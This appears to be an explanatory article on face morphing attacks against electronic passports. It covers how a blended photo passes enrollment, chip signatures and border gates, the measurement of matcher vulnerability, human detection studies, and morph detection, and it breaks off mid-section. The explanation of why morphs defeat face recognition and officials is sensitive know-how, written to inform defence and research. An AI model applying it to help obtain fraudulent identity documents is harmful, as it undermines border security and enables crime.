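# Face Morphing Attacks on Passports and the Problem of Adversaries Who Control Enrollment Data

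## How a passport photo becomes a trusted record, and what a morph does to it

A face morph is a single image that blends photographs of two or more people, whom researchers call its contributors. A good morph resembles each contributor closely enough that an official or face recognition software accepts it as an ordinary photo of that person. In a morphing attack, one contributor submits the image with a passport application. The passport office accepts it and issues a genuine passport, which two people can then use to travel. The research literature usually describes an accomplice with a clean record who applies for the passport and a wanted criminal who travels on it.

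Electronic passports and automated border gates make this a serious problem. An e-passport carries a chip that holds the bearer's photo and personal details in digital form. Over a billion are in circulation, from more than 140 issuers, according to *ePassport Basics* by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets passport standards. At a gate, a camera takes a live photo of the traveler, and software compares it with the reference photo on the chip. Enrollment is when an authority first captures and stores a person's biometric data as the reference for later checks. A morphing attack deceives the authority at this step, so nobody has to hack a gate, alter a document or wear a disguise at the border.

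Busch, Caillebotte and colleagues (2019), in *Face Morphing Attacks*, trace the idea to a conference talk that Matthew Lewis and Philip Statham gave in 2004. In 2009, a draft international standard on biometric security mentioned "morphed facial images" among the things an attacker might plant in a reference database. Little came of either. Then Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2014), in *The Magic Passport*, named the problem and were the first to demonstrate that the attack was feasible. Their abstract is a short story in which a criminal sees an advertisement for cheap flights, remembers that he cannot use his own passport without being arrested, and calls a good friend. Work on countermeasures began only after that paper.

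### From the application to the chip

In many countries the applicant supplies the photo. Venkatesh, Ramachandra and colleagues (2020), in *Face Morphing Attack Generation & Detection*, found that most passport offices took a printed picture, while New Zealand, Estonia and Ireland also accepted a digital file for renewals. Busch and colleagues called letting applicants supply the photo a "fundamental weakness" and wanted European states to take the photos themselves, as Norway and Sweden already did. When the applicant supplies the photo, the office doesn't know its history and has to judge it from the image alone.

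Part of that judgment is whether the portrait meets ICAO's format rules, which cover such things as resolution and exposure. *Face Recognition Systems under Morphing Attacks*, by Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues, cites a rule requiring at least 90 pixels between the eyes. A morph has to meet these rules like any other portrait, but none of them tests whether it combines more than one person's face.

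An official may also compare the photo with the applicant. A morph can pass this check because the photo does look like the accomplice, who applies under their own name and with their own birth certificate. Everything on the form is true. Only the photo is false, because it includes the features of a second person, whom the official has probably never seen.

*FATE MORPH Part 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes further checks an agency can run on an application photo. The agency can search for the face among all its past applicants, compare the photo with earlier pictures of the same applicant, or run software that looks for signs of morphing. The guide leaves the choice to each agency, based on its own estimate of its risk. Some of these checks depend on earlier records, and a first-time applicant has no earlier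 passport photos on file.

Once the office approves the application, it prints the photo on the data page and writes it to the chip. The digital copy takes up only about 12 kilobytes, according to *Morphing Attack Detection* (Busch, 2023), and is stored with about 5 kilobytes of text and, in European Union passports, two fingerprint images of about 10 kilobytes each. The photo the applicant handed over is now the state's own record of what the holder looks like, and it may stay in use for ten years.

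### What the digital signature proves

The issuing state protects the chip's contents with a digital signature, which it produces using a secret private key. Anyone may hold the matching public key and use it to verify the signature, but it cannot produce one.

E-passports use two levels of keys, as ICAO's *ePassport Validation Roadmap Tool Basics* explains. A national authority, the Country Signing Certification Authority, uses its private key to sign certificates for "document signers", which use their own private keys to sign individual passports. A border system checks the passport's signature against the document signer's certificate, then checks that certificate against the national authority's. Verification fails if anyone has changed even one character of the data on the chip.

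This check is called passive authentication. According to ICAO's *ePassport Validation Roadmap Tool System Requirements*, it is the minimum a border should do with an e-passport, and it confirms that the proper authority saved the data and that nobody has tampered with them since. A summary table in the underlying technical standard, ICAO's *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2015), states that passive authentication proves the contents are "authentic and not changed" but does not prevent an exact copy of the chip or unauthorized reading. Optional methods in the same table address those gaps. None of them tests whether the photo was truthful when the state signed it, and no cryptographic method could, because a signature shows only which authority signed the data and that the data haven't changed.

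A passport containing a morph therefore passes the signature check, and correctly, because the state did sign that data. If the criminal had instead obtained the accomplice's ordinary passport and overwritten the photo on the chip with their own, the signature would no longer match the data and the check would reveal the alteration. Submitting a morph before the passport is issued achieves much the same end, but with a valid state signature. *Understanding Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) in Passport Management*, a guide from the industry body Secure Identity Alliance, sums up the verification of chip data with the words "If so, it can be trusted; if not, it can't." That is true of where the data came from, but it could easily be read as a broader claim.

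The system for withdrawing trust doesn't help much either. States publish lists of compromised certificates, and ICAO requires a new list every 90 days. In a morphing case nobody has stolen a key, so there is no compromised certificate to list. Revoking the document signer's certificate anyway would affect every passport it covers, which by common practice can be up to 100,000. A state can cancel the one bad passport, but it has to find out about it first.

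### What happens at the gate

*Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015), from Frontex, the European Union's border agency, sets out the checks at an automated gate. The gate inspects the booklet optically and reads the chip. It verifies the signature and the certificate behind it, checks whether the issuer has revoked that certificate, and tests the integrity of each block of data. It also compares the printed personal details with the electronic ones. A passport containing a morph passes all these checks. Comparing the printed portrait with the one on the chip would not help either, because both are the same morph.

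For the remaining check, the gate takes several live frames of the traveler's face and compares them with the reference photo. The number of frames varies by manufacturer, according to Busch. This comparison is the only step at the gate that links the document to the body of the person carrying it, and it does not test whether the reference photo itself is accurate.

Modern face recognition software compares two photos by using a neural network to convert each into an embedding, a list of perhaps 128 or 512 numbers. Developers train the network to produce embeddings that are close together for photos of the same person, even when light, expression or age differ, and far apart for photos of different people. The software then computes a similarity score from the two embeddings, often by treating them as arrows in space and taking the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the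 arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

A score is not yet a decision. For that the system needs a threshold, above which it declares that the two photos show the same person. There is no natural place to put it. In a training presentation, NIST describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to implement a policy, and the policy is a choice between two kinds of error:

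- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts.
- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that the software wrongly rejects.

Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. For unlocking a phone, NIST suggests that a good trade-off is for a random stranger to get in once in 10,000 attempts and for the owner to be locked out once in 100,000. The European Union's Entry/Exit System, which registers travelers from outside the bloc, requires an FNMR below 1 percent for faces at a fixed FMR, according to Biometric Update's *EU sets biometric standards for Entry Exit System*. At an airport with 20,000 such travelers a day, that limit would still allow up to 200 wrong rejections daily, each of which an officer has to sort out. Operators therefore have a strong reason not to set thresholds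 very high.

Testers measure the FMR by comparing bona fide photos, which each show one person, of unrelated people. An FMR of one in 10,000 therefore means that a stranger holding someone else's passport would rarely get through. It gives no such assurance about a morph, because a morph is made partly from the face of the person at the gate.

Scherhag and colleagues illustrate this with scores from a commercial product, whose default threshold of 0.5 corresponded to an FMR of 0.1 percent. Photos of the two contributors scored 0.03 against each other, well below the threshold. The morph of the two scored between 0.75 and 0.94 against other photos of each contributor. This single example, chosen as an illustration, cannot show how often morphs succeed, but it does show that software can clearly distinguish two people and still accept both of them against one image.

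### Why one image can match two faces

The geometry of embeddings explains how that is possible. If two people's embeddings, a and b, have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.2, the angle between them is about 78 degrees. With a threshold of, say, 0.4, the software correctly treats them as different people.

Now consider the point halfway between them. To find it, add the two embeddings and rescale the result to length 1. The squared length of a + b is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.4, so the similarity between the halfway point and a is

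(1 + 0.2) / √2.4 = √0.6 ≈ 0.77.

By symmetry, its similarity to b is the same. An image with this embedding would easily match both people, although they do not come close to matching each other. The point lies about 39 degrees from each of them, and the threshold for a match is about 66 degrees.

If two embeddings have similarity s, the point halfway between them scores √((1 + s)/2) against each. Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2021), in *Worst-Case Morphs*, write this score as cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the two embeddings. They treat it as an upper bound, since no other point scores higher against whichever contributor it matches less well. Even if the software finds no resemblance between two faces (s = 0), their halfway point scores 0.71 against each.

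To exclude the halfway point in the example, an operator would have to raise the threshold from 0.4 to above 0.77, which would also reject many honest travelers. Ngan and Grother point out that a person's score against their own passport photo drops as the face ages over a decade, after an injury or plastic surgery, or when one of the pictures is poor. Software that tolerates these differences has to accept a wide region around each reference photo, and the wider that region is, the more easily it includes two people.

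The example is idealized, because blending two pictures does not necessarily average their embeddings, and a real morph may not land at the midpoint. Kelly and colleagues show that ordinary morphs fall short of the bound. *Face Re-morphing* (Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki, 2026) says only that a morph's embedding lies roughly in the region between those of its contributors, so it is less similar to either one than two photos of the same person typically are to each other. The live photo adds some variation too, since no two pictures of a traveler produce exactly the same embedding. But in the example, a morph that scored only 0.5 against each contributor's live photo, well short of 0.77, would still open the gate for both.

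How often real morphs clear the thresholds of real software has to be measured. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported in May 2026 that developers were getting better at detecting morphs, but face recognition itself was not.

### Families of morphs

Researchers sort morphs into three broad families by the kind of software that produces them. Landmark blending works directly on the two photographs, lining up corresponding features, such as the eyes and mouth, and mixing the pictures into one.

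A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image generator against a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. The generator can then produce a new face by mixing its internal descriptions of two people.

Diffusion models, the newest of the three, learn to build an image by gradually removing noise. They too can render one face from a mixture of two descriptions.

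The 2020 survey by Venkatesh and colleagues divided the field into landmark methods and deep learning, which at the time meant GANs. Six years later, Jin and colleagues work with all three families. The gate accepts a morph made by any method if its comparison score is above the threshold. The method matters more for detection, and Ngan and Grother warn that software trained to spot the traces of one morphing method often does poorly on a method it was not trained on.

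### Related attacks

Several other attacks also end with the wrong person getting through a face check. What separates them is who controls which data, and when.

| Attack | Who controls what | When | Result of the passport's signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morph | The applicant controls the reference photo | Before the state issues the passport | Passes: the state signed the morph |
| Forged passport | A forger controls the booklet or the data on the chip | After issue, or with no issue at all | Fails if the forger altered or invented the chip data |
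| Lookalike | The traveler controls only the choice of whose genuine passport to carry | At the border | Passes: the data are genuine and the photo is honest |
| Presentation attack | The person before the camera controls what it sees, such as a mask, a print or a screen | During capture, at enrollment or at the gate | Passes if the passport is genuine: the signature does not cover the live photo |
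| Injection attack | An intruder controls the data stream behind the camera | During capture, at enrollment or at the gate | Passes if the passport is genuine, for the same reason |
| Poisoned training set | A contributor of training data controls some of the examples from which a model learns | Before the software goes into use | Passes if the passport is genuine: the signature does not cover the software |

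The chip signature protects best against forgery. Ngan and Grother call a passport issued with a morphed photo "fraudulently obtained genuine." Because the passport is genuine, an examiner who looks for signs of forgery will find none, which makes these passports a problem for border authorities.

In practice, the attack closest to morphing is traveling on a lookalike's passport. In both cases the passport is real, but the traveler is not the person named in it. The lookalike's photo has to resemble the traveler already, whereas a morphed photo is altered to resemble the traveler before the state signs it. In the worked example above, the second person would score 0.2 against an ordinary photo of the first and fail, but would score 0.77 against an ideal morph. Venkatesh and colleagues note that the border log shows the accomplice crossing and contains no trace of the criminal.

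Presentation and injection attacks tamper with capture, so they can happen at enrollment or at the gate. At the gate, they falsify the live photo and leave the reference photo unchanged. The 2009 standard made a similar distinction between a false characteristic that an attacker "injected electrically" and one that the attacker "planted in the reference database". At enrollment, however, an attack on capture can also corrupt the reference. Busch and colleagues worry about an applicant who sits for an official photo in a mask made from a morphed face, and Ngan and Grother about someone who holds a tablet showing a morph up to the camera of an unattended photo booth. In both cases, a presentation attack would put a morph on the chip. A passport office that takes its own photos prevents applicants from simply submitting a morph, but it still has to guard against these attacks.

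Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in the data from which a model learns. As in morphing, an outsider supplies data that an institution then treats as true. But a morph corrupts one reference photo in one passport, for the benefit of the people blended into it, and leaves the recognition software unchanged. Poisoned training data change the model itself, so they can affect people whose own reference photos are genuine. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular signal is present. Software with a backdoor may pass ordinary accuracy tests with its error rates unchanged.

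## Tests of whether face recognition software and people accept morphs

A morph has to get past software that compares faces and, in many cases, officials who look at them. Ferrara and colleagues ran the first experiments in the 2014 paper that named the problem. They blended photos of two people, and commercial face recognition software matched the result to each of them. A later web page by the same group, the University of Bologna's *Face Morphing*, calls such software "very sensitive" to the attack. *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022), citing the 2014 paper, reports that qualified face comparison experts failed to recognize any of 18 altered photos as morphs.

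The experiment showed that the attack could work, but not how often it would. Ferrara and Franco report in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing* (2022) that several studies found the same weakness, even in controlled conditions where face recognition is otherwise very accurate. Some early tests may have made morphs too easy to accept, though. Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues noted in *Deep Face Representations for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2020) that earlier work had used live photos that looked almost like passport photos, and they repeated the test on their own new photo collections.

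### Counting the morphs that work for both people

The usual measure of success is the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR). "Mated" means that testers compare each morph with photos of its own contributors. A morph counts as a success only if it matches every contributor, because two people gain nothing from sharing a passport that works for only one of them. With two contributors, the MMPMR is the share of morphs whose lower match score is above the software's threshold.

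Take five invented morphs and a threshold of 0.40:

| Morph | Score against contributor A | Score against contributor B | Matches both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.33 | No |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | No |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.58 | Yes |

Three of the five morphs match both contributors, so the MMPMR is 60 percent. Seven of the ten individual comparisons succeed, but using that 70 percent rate would overstate the danger, because morph 2 would open the gate for only one of its contributors. At a threshold of 0.50, only morph 1 matches both contributors, and the MMPMR falls to 20 percent.

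An MMPMR therefore means little without the threshold used to measure it, because software that rejected everyone would get a perfect score of zero. For this reason, *Deep Face Representations* also reports a figure that relates the MMPMR to the share of honest comparisons the software accepts.

Gates take several live photos, so there is more than one way to count whether a morph succeeds. *Morphing Attack Potential* (Ferrara, Maltoni and colleagues, 2022) describes three. Suppose contributor A matches the morph in eight of ten live photos and contributor B in five of ten. The most lenient method counts this as a success because each person matched at least once. A probabilistic method multiplies 0.8 by 0.5 and gives 0.4. The strictest method requires every live photo of both people to match, so it gives zero. Two laboratories could therefore test the same morphs on the same software and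 report very different success rates if they used different methods.

### Why better software is still easy to fool

The main independent test of matchers is NIST's *FATE MORPH*, part of the agency's Face Analysis Technology Evaluation. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an FMR of 0.0001, then plots the algorithm's MMPMR against its FNMR on ordinary photos. A good algorithm would be low on both. The graph includes general-purpose matchers, which may not have been designed with morphs in mind, and matchers that developers submitted as resistant to morphing.

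Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022) gave some examples in *FRVT MORPH*, a slide presentation under the evaluation's former name. One general-purpose matcher wrongly rejected fewer than 1 percent of honest comparisons and had an MMPMR of 24 percent. Another had an FNMR of 1.2 percent and an MMPMR of 39 percent. A "morph resistant" algorithm had an MMPMR of only 4.8 percent, but its FNMR was 11.2 percent. At an airport with 20,000 travelers a day, it would wrongly reject about 2,240 of them, against 240 for the algorithm with an FNMR of 1.2 percent. Another matcher had an MMPMR of 11 percent and an FNMR of 2.4 percent, so the trade-off is not rigid, but in these examples the two algorithms with the lowest MMPMRs wrongly rejected more honest travelers than the other two.

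Biometric Update reported that Mei Ngan of NIST showed graphs for five leading developers (Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC) at a European Association for Biometrics workshop in May 2026. Over seven years, their software's ordinary miss rates had fallen markedly, but its vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all.

The likely reason is that face recognition software can improve without getting better at rejecting morphs. Developers usually train their networks on ordinary photos, and testers set thresholds with ordinary photos. Suppose an older product needs a threshold of 0.4 to keep false matches at the required rate, and a newer one separates people well enough to need only 0.3. The newer product will reject fewer honest travelers. A morph that scores 0.5 against both contributors will pass on either product, and by a wider margin on the newer one. NIST's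 trend is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

NIST's threshold is also stricter than the usual border setting. *Deep Face Representations* and *Morphing Attack Potential* both follow Frontex's guidance and use an FMR of 0.1 percent, ten times NIST's. At a looser threshold, the same software accepts at least as many morphs.

Ngan also suggested that if developers concentrate on "the twins problem", which is how to tell identical twins apart, then "the morphing problem may naturally go away." If twins' embeddings had a similarity of 0.8, for example, software could separate them only with a threshold above 0.8. That threshold would also exclude the halfway point between two unrelated people, which has a similarity of about 0.71 to each of them. But developers might instead train a network to place twins far apart and leave the threshold at 0.4. The twins would then fail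 to match each other, but the halfway point between two strangers would still match both. So solving the twins problem would stop morphs only if software accepted a narrower range of faces for each person, and it would have to do this without rejecting people whose photo is nine years old. Someone's face may well change more in nine years than it differs from a twin's today.

### The Morphing Attack Potential table

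The MMPMR covers one set of morphs on one piece of software, but a traveler with a morphed passport may encounter gates from several manufacturers and get several attempts at each. The international standard ISO/IEC 20059, *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025), accounts for this with Morphing Attack Potential (MAP), a measure that Ferrara and colleagues proposed in 2022.

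MAP is a table with a row for each number of successful attempts, r, and a column for each number of face recognition systems, c. Each cell gives the share of morphs that both contributors can match in at least r attempts on at least c systems.

The table shows invented results for four morphs tested on two systems, X and Y, with three live photos of each contributor. Each cell shows how many of the three photos matched the morph.

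| Morph | A on X | B on X | A on Y | B on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The MAP table that follows from these counts is:

| Successful attempts needed | At least one system | Both systems |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 75% | 25% |
| At least 2 | 50% | 25% |
| All 3 | 25% | 0% |

If one match per contributor is enough, the MMPMR on system X is 75 percent, the same as the top left cell. Reading down the table shows how reliably the morphs work, and reading across shows on how many systems they work. Most of the success on X is fragile. Morph 2 succeeds only because one photo of contributor B happens to match. Morph 3 works more consistently, but only on X. Only Morph 1 works on both systems, and on Y it does not get three matches out of three for both contributors.

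The formula counts systems separately for each contributor. If only system X had matched morph 4 to A and only system Y had matched it to B, the morph would still count in the first column, although no single gate would have admitted both people.

Ferrara and colleagues computed the table for 5,748 morphs of 150 people, using ten simulated gate photos of each contributor and four publicly available algorithms. About 40 percent of the morphs matched at least one photo of each contributor on at least one algorithm, but only 1.3 percent did so on all four. When a morph had to match all ten photos of each contributor, 7.6 percent succeeded on at least one algorithm, and the share that succeeded on all four rounded to zero.

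Those figures probably understate the danger at real gates. The researchers avoided commercial systems so as not to expose weaknesses in gates already in use, and three of their four algorithms wrongly rejected between 27 and 32 percent of comparisons between images of the same person. Frontex's guidance allows 5 percent. Software that rejects so many honest travelers will also reject many morphs, and the researchers attribute the low figures mainly to this.

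The standard also links MAP to the testing of morph detectors. It defines the morphing attack classification error rate (MACER) as the share of morphs a detector misses and the bona fide sample classification error rate (BSCER) as the share of bona fide photos it wrongly flags. Testers can calculate the MACER for only those morphs that reach a chosen cell of the MAP table, which excludes morphs that would have failed at the gate without a detector. ISO/IEC cautions that measuring resistance in this way is not a security evaluation. A MAP table describes a collection of morphs, and its columns do not show which system failed.

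### How viewers respond to a warning

People are good at recognizing faces they know but much worse at comparing unfamiliar faces, as passport officers must. *Fraudulent ID using face morphs* (Robertson, Kramer and Burton, 2017) cites earlier work in which passport officers matched faces no better than untrained students did.

Their own experiments, at the University of York, tested what happens when one of the photos is a morph. In the first, 28 students acted as passport officers. They saw a photo of a traveler beside a passport photo and decided whether the two matched. Nobody had told them about morphs. They accepted 91 percent of passport photos that showed the traveler, 8 percent of those that showed somebody else, and 68 percent of morphs that blended the traveler equally with another person. Guessing would have produced 50 percent in each case.

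In the second experiment another 42 students saw the same pictures, but first read an explanation of morphing with examples. They could also answer "morph". Their acceptance of the equal blends fell to 21 percent. This was a large improvement from a few sentences of instruction, though still well above the 8 percent for a photo of a different person. (A report from the May 2026 workshop, Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, put the improvement at only 10 percent. The published drop is 47 percentage points.)

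*Detecting morphed passport photos* (Robertson, Mungall and colleagues, 2018) then tested whether practice would help further, with 80 visitors to a public workshop. This time, participants had to find the morphs without any trusted photo for comparison. Each screen showed ten faces, five of them morphs, and the instructions mentioned only "digitally manipulated" pictures. Participants found 48 percent of the morphs and wrongly picked only about a quarter of the genuine photos. They therefore had some ability to tell the two apart, but not much, although the researchers describe the 48 percent as chance level.

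Everyone then read some basic advice. Half the group did 20 practice rounds in which they chose the morph from a pair and learned the right answer each time, while the other half did an unrelated puzzle. Afterward, those who had only read the advice found 71 percent of the morphs, and those who had also practiced found 79 percent. So most of the gain came from the advice. The extra gain from practice was statistically significant, but only people who had started out badly benefited.

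Both studies used morphs with visible flaws, and the advice told viewers where to look for them. In *Face morphing attacks: Investigating detection with humans and computers*, Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019) repeated the Strathclyde design with 80 new participants and better morphs, and the benefit disappeared. The new participants were right 51 percent of the time in the practice rounds, compared with 89 percent in the Strathclyde study and 50 percent for guessing, and they were no better at the end of practice than at the start. In a second experiment, viewers judged one photo at a time. Those who had read advice suited to the new morphs scored 57 percent, compared with 54 percent for those who hadn't, a difference too small to rule out chance.

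The same team also ran a test in person. Forty-seven students each approached 30 strangers on campus, showed each of them a passport-sized photo and asked, "Is the image a photo of me?" The 1,410 strangers said yes to 83 percent of genuine photos, 16 percent of photos of a similar-looking person and 49 percent of morphs. Only 15 of the 470 people who saw a morph volunteered that the picture looked computer-made. After reading a page about morphs, 64 percent of the 470 called the picture a morph, but so did 36 percent of those who saw a genuine photo.

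That 49 percent is not the human equivalent of an MMPMR. Acceptance of the morph ranged from none of the ten people asked to all ten, depending on the student. The researchers could compare both contributors for 19 of the morphs, and the two people passed equally often in only one case. Most of the morphs looked noticeably more like one person than the other, so the share that would have worked well for both was probably lower than the average suggests.

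### How specialists compare

In a 2016 experiment, Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni asked 44 border guards and 543 other people to match morphs against photos of real people. The guards accepted about 75 percent of the morphs and the others about 58 percent, although professionals might be expected to do better than students or passers-by, who have little reason to care about the answer.

Godage and colleagues ran a much larger study of specialists. They compared 103 students with 469 people who check identities for a living, mostly government employees, from more than 40 countries. The main task, called differential detection, used 400 pairs of photos. Each participant saw a trusted live photo beside a suspect photo and had to decide whether the suspect photo was bona fide or morphed. Most of the specialists also did single-image detection, judging 180 photos with nothing to compare them against.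 Guessing would score 50 percent on either task.

| Group | Participants in the differential task | Differential accuracy | Single-image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 103 | 56.9% | Did not take part |
| Document examiners, first line | 38 | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Passport, visa and ID case handlers | 150 | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Border guards | 30 | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Document examiners, second line | 40 | 68.6% | 62.6% |
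| Face comparison experts | 44 | 72.6% | 64.6% |

The face comparison experts did significantly better than the other specialists. Length of training made no clear difference. Specialists with more than five years of training in facial examination averaged 62.5 percent on the differential task, about the same as those with none. Individual scores ranged from 19.75 to 99.5 percent, varying far more than the averages for each profession.

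The published table gives border guards and a mixed group of "other" specialists the same two averages, to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error in one of the rows.

The mix of pictures is a bigger concern. By the study's breakdown, 384 of the 400 pairs contained a morph. The researchers define accuracy as the average of the share of morphs caught and the share of bona fide photos correctly passed, so a person who called everything a morph would score only 50 percent. But the highest and lowest individual scores are all multiples of a quarter of one percent, which fits a plain share of 400 answers but not the stated formula with this mix of pairs. If the scores are plain shares, calling everything a morph would have earned 96 percent. This makes individual scores near 100 percent harder to interpret than the overall average, which depends little on the method of scoring.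 On unretouched digital morphs, the average specialist missed 39 percent and wrongly flagged 37 percent of bona fide photos, which gives an accuracy of 61 or 62 percent either way.

The same doubt applies to the study's most encouraging finding, that average accuracy rose from 57.5 percent in the first hundred pairs to 69.5 percent in the last hundred. Godage and colleagues take this as a sign that seeing many examples teaches people to spot morphs. But participants saw their score after every hundred pairs, and nearly all the pairs contained morphs, so they could have raised their score by answering "morph" more often. The researchers acknowledge that the feedback may have biased the result.

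### Choosing people with a talent for faces

If training does little and ability varies so much, an agency might do better to select its examiners for ability than to train them. Robertson argued at the May 2026 workshop that border agencies should assign front-line checks to "super-recognizers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognize or match faces.

His own experiments offer some support. Among the York students who knew about morphs, individuals spotted from 14 to 100 percent of the equal blends. Those who were good at noticing that two ordinary photos showed different people tended to be better at spotting morphs, though the correlation was modest (0.36). It appeared again at Strathclyde among people who had received only the advice (0.40), but not among those who had practiced. Some York students matched ordinary faces perfectly but were very poor at spotting morphs.

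The preprint *The super-recogniser advantage extends to the detection of digitally manipulated faces* provides more direct evidence by comparing super-recognizers with typical viewers on two tests using manipulated passport photos. The super-recognizers were significantly better at detecting morphs, according to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU).

Police forces have gone further with selection than border agencies. Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting police super-recognisers*, screened 1,600 Australian officers and chose 38. As a group, these officers were 20 percent better than controls on laboratory tests of face memory and matching, and they equaled or surpassed the forensic specialists who already did such work for the police. Individual accuracy varied, and the researchers needed strict criteria to exclude weaker performers. Ramon and Vowels (2026),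 in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, tested Berlin police officers with authentic forensic images and found that super-recognizers did better as a group. They noted that the case for using super-recognizers in law enforcement had previously rested on a single study with few images and mostly civilian participants.

Neither police study was about morphs. Finding one face among many is a different skill from noticing that a face is a blend, and a good morph resembles the person holding the passport. Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021), in *When two fields collide*, found that laboratory and forensic researchers define and identify super-recognizers differently. The Australian force selected about one officer in 42, which might be enough to staff a desk for suspicious cases but not every passport counter. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends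 on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026) notes that many organizations that have people check the software's decisions employ staff with no formal training in comparing faces, or don't give them time for a thorough comparison.

### Pairs, picture quality and rarity

None of these experiments, on software or people, shows how often real attacks succeed, because every result depends on which faces the researchers paired. Godage and colleagues had an expert choose people who resembled each other in age, gender, ethnicity and skin color. Kramer and colleagues paired whichever students had volunteered, matching them on general features such as hair color. An average over such pairs could be too low, because a criminal needs only one suitable accomplice, or too high, because few criminals have a large pool of willing lookalikes to choose from.

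The drop from 89 to 51 percent in the practice rounds shows that picture quality matters just as much, at least for human viewers. For face recognition software, Ferrara and colleagues found that printing and scanning a morph made almost no difference. At least one algorithm accepted 40.5 percent of digital morphs and 39.1 percent of printed and scanned ones at least once.

Morphs were far more common in these tests than they are at a border, where nearly every passport photo is genuine. They made up half the photos in the Strathclyde arrays and 96 percent of the pairs that Godage and colleagues showed to specialists. Suppose 10,000 travelers, one of them carrying a morph, pass an examiner who performs like the average specialist on digital photos. The examiner would have about a 61 percent chance of catching that traveler and would wrongly flag some 3,700 others. No officer could work that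 way for long, and one who became less suspicious to keep the line moving would miss more morphs. Robertson, Mungall and colleagues also left open whether the benefit of training lasts in people who may rarely see a morph at work.

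## Detecting a morph from the photo alone

When someone applies for a first passport, the office usually has no earlier photo to compare with the new one. Any check for morphing has to rely on the submitted photo alone, which researchers call single-image morphing attack detection (S-MAD). The specialists Godage and colleagues tested did only slightly better than guessing. Software might do better because it can measure traces too faint for people to see.

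### Traces of blending

Landmark blending never lines up two faces perfectly, and the mismatch can leave ghostly outlines or doubled edges. In *SelfMAD*, Ivanovska, Todorov and colleagues (2025) mapped the parts of a picture that most influenced their detector, which were the eyes, nostrils, lip borders and hair.

Mixing two faces also smooths away pores and fine lines. Some early detectors checked for this smoothing by counting small patterns of light and dark among neighboring pixels. Others examined camera noise. A sensor's light-sensitive cells are never quite identical, so each camera leaves a faint, fixed pattern in its pictures, and warping and mixing two photos disturbs that pattern.

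Frequency patterns take a little more explaining. The Fourier transform breaks a picture down into waves, with low frequencies for broad shading and high ones for fine detail. In natural photos the strength S of the waves falls off roughly as a power of their frequency f, so that S = C/f^α. If α were 1, for example, doubling the frequency would halve the strength. On logarithmic scales this relation is a straight line:

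log S(f) = log C − α log f

*FD-MAD* (Paulo, Proença and Neves, 2026) fits such a line to each photo and keeps only the residual, the difference between the measured strengths and the line. Morphs tend to deviate from the line at middle and high frequencies, because warping and blending disturb fine detail and image generators leave regular patterns. The detector measures the residual for the whole face and separately for each eye, the nose and the mouth, then combines the results.

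None of these traces proves that a photo blends two people's faces. Heavy retouching also smooths skin, and an honest applicant may well have had their portrait retouched.

### How testers count the errors

A detector gives each photo a score, and its operator chooses the threshold above which a photo counts as a suspected morph. The MACER is the share of morphs that score below the threshold and are missed, and the BSCER is the share of bona fide photos that score above it and are wrongly flagged. Many recent papers still use the older names, APCER and BPCER.

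In an invented example of ten photos, the five morphs score 0.92, 0.81, 0.67, 0.58 and 0.38, and the five bona fide photos score 0.71, 0.44, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.10.

| Threshold | Morphs missed | MACER | Bona fide photos flagged | BSCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0 of 5 | 0% |

Plotting these pairs of error rates for every threshold gives the detector's trade-off curve. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the point where the two rates are equal, here 20 percent. A detector with an EER of 50 percent is no better than guessing. Above 50 percent, the detector tends to give bona fide photos higher scores than morphs, and reversing its answers would improve it.

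The EER is useful for comparing detectors, but a passport office would rarely want to operate at the threshold that produces it. At that threshold, a detector with an EER of 5 percent would flag about 500 of every 10,000 honest applicants. The EER also doesn't show how steeply one error rises as the other falls. On the MAD22 benchmark, FD-MAD had an average EER of 6.12 percent, but to miss only 1 percent of morphs, it had to flag 40.10 percent of bona fide photos. Testers find the EER by trying every threshold on photos they already know to be morphed or bona fide, whereas an office has to set its threshold in advance.

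### Three ways to train a detector

The obvious method is to train a program on many bona fide photos and many morphs, each correctly labeled. Paulo and colleagues trained FD-MAD this way on SMDD, a public collection of computer-generated faces and morphs made from such faces with a single landmark tool. Ramachandra (2026) trained *R-FLoRA* on photos of real people and seven kinds of morph. R-FLoRA leaves a large general-purpose image model unchanged and trains only small additions, about 2 percent of the total, which use measurements of the photo's fine detail to steer the model.

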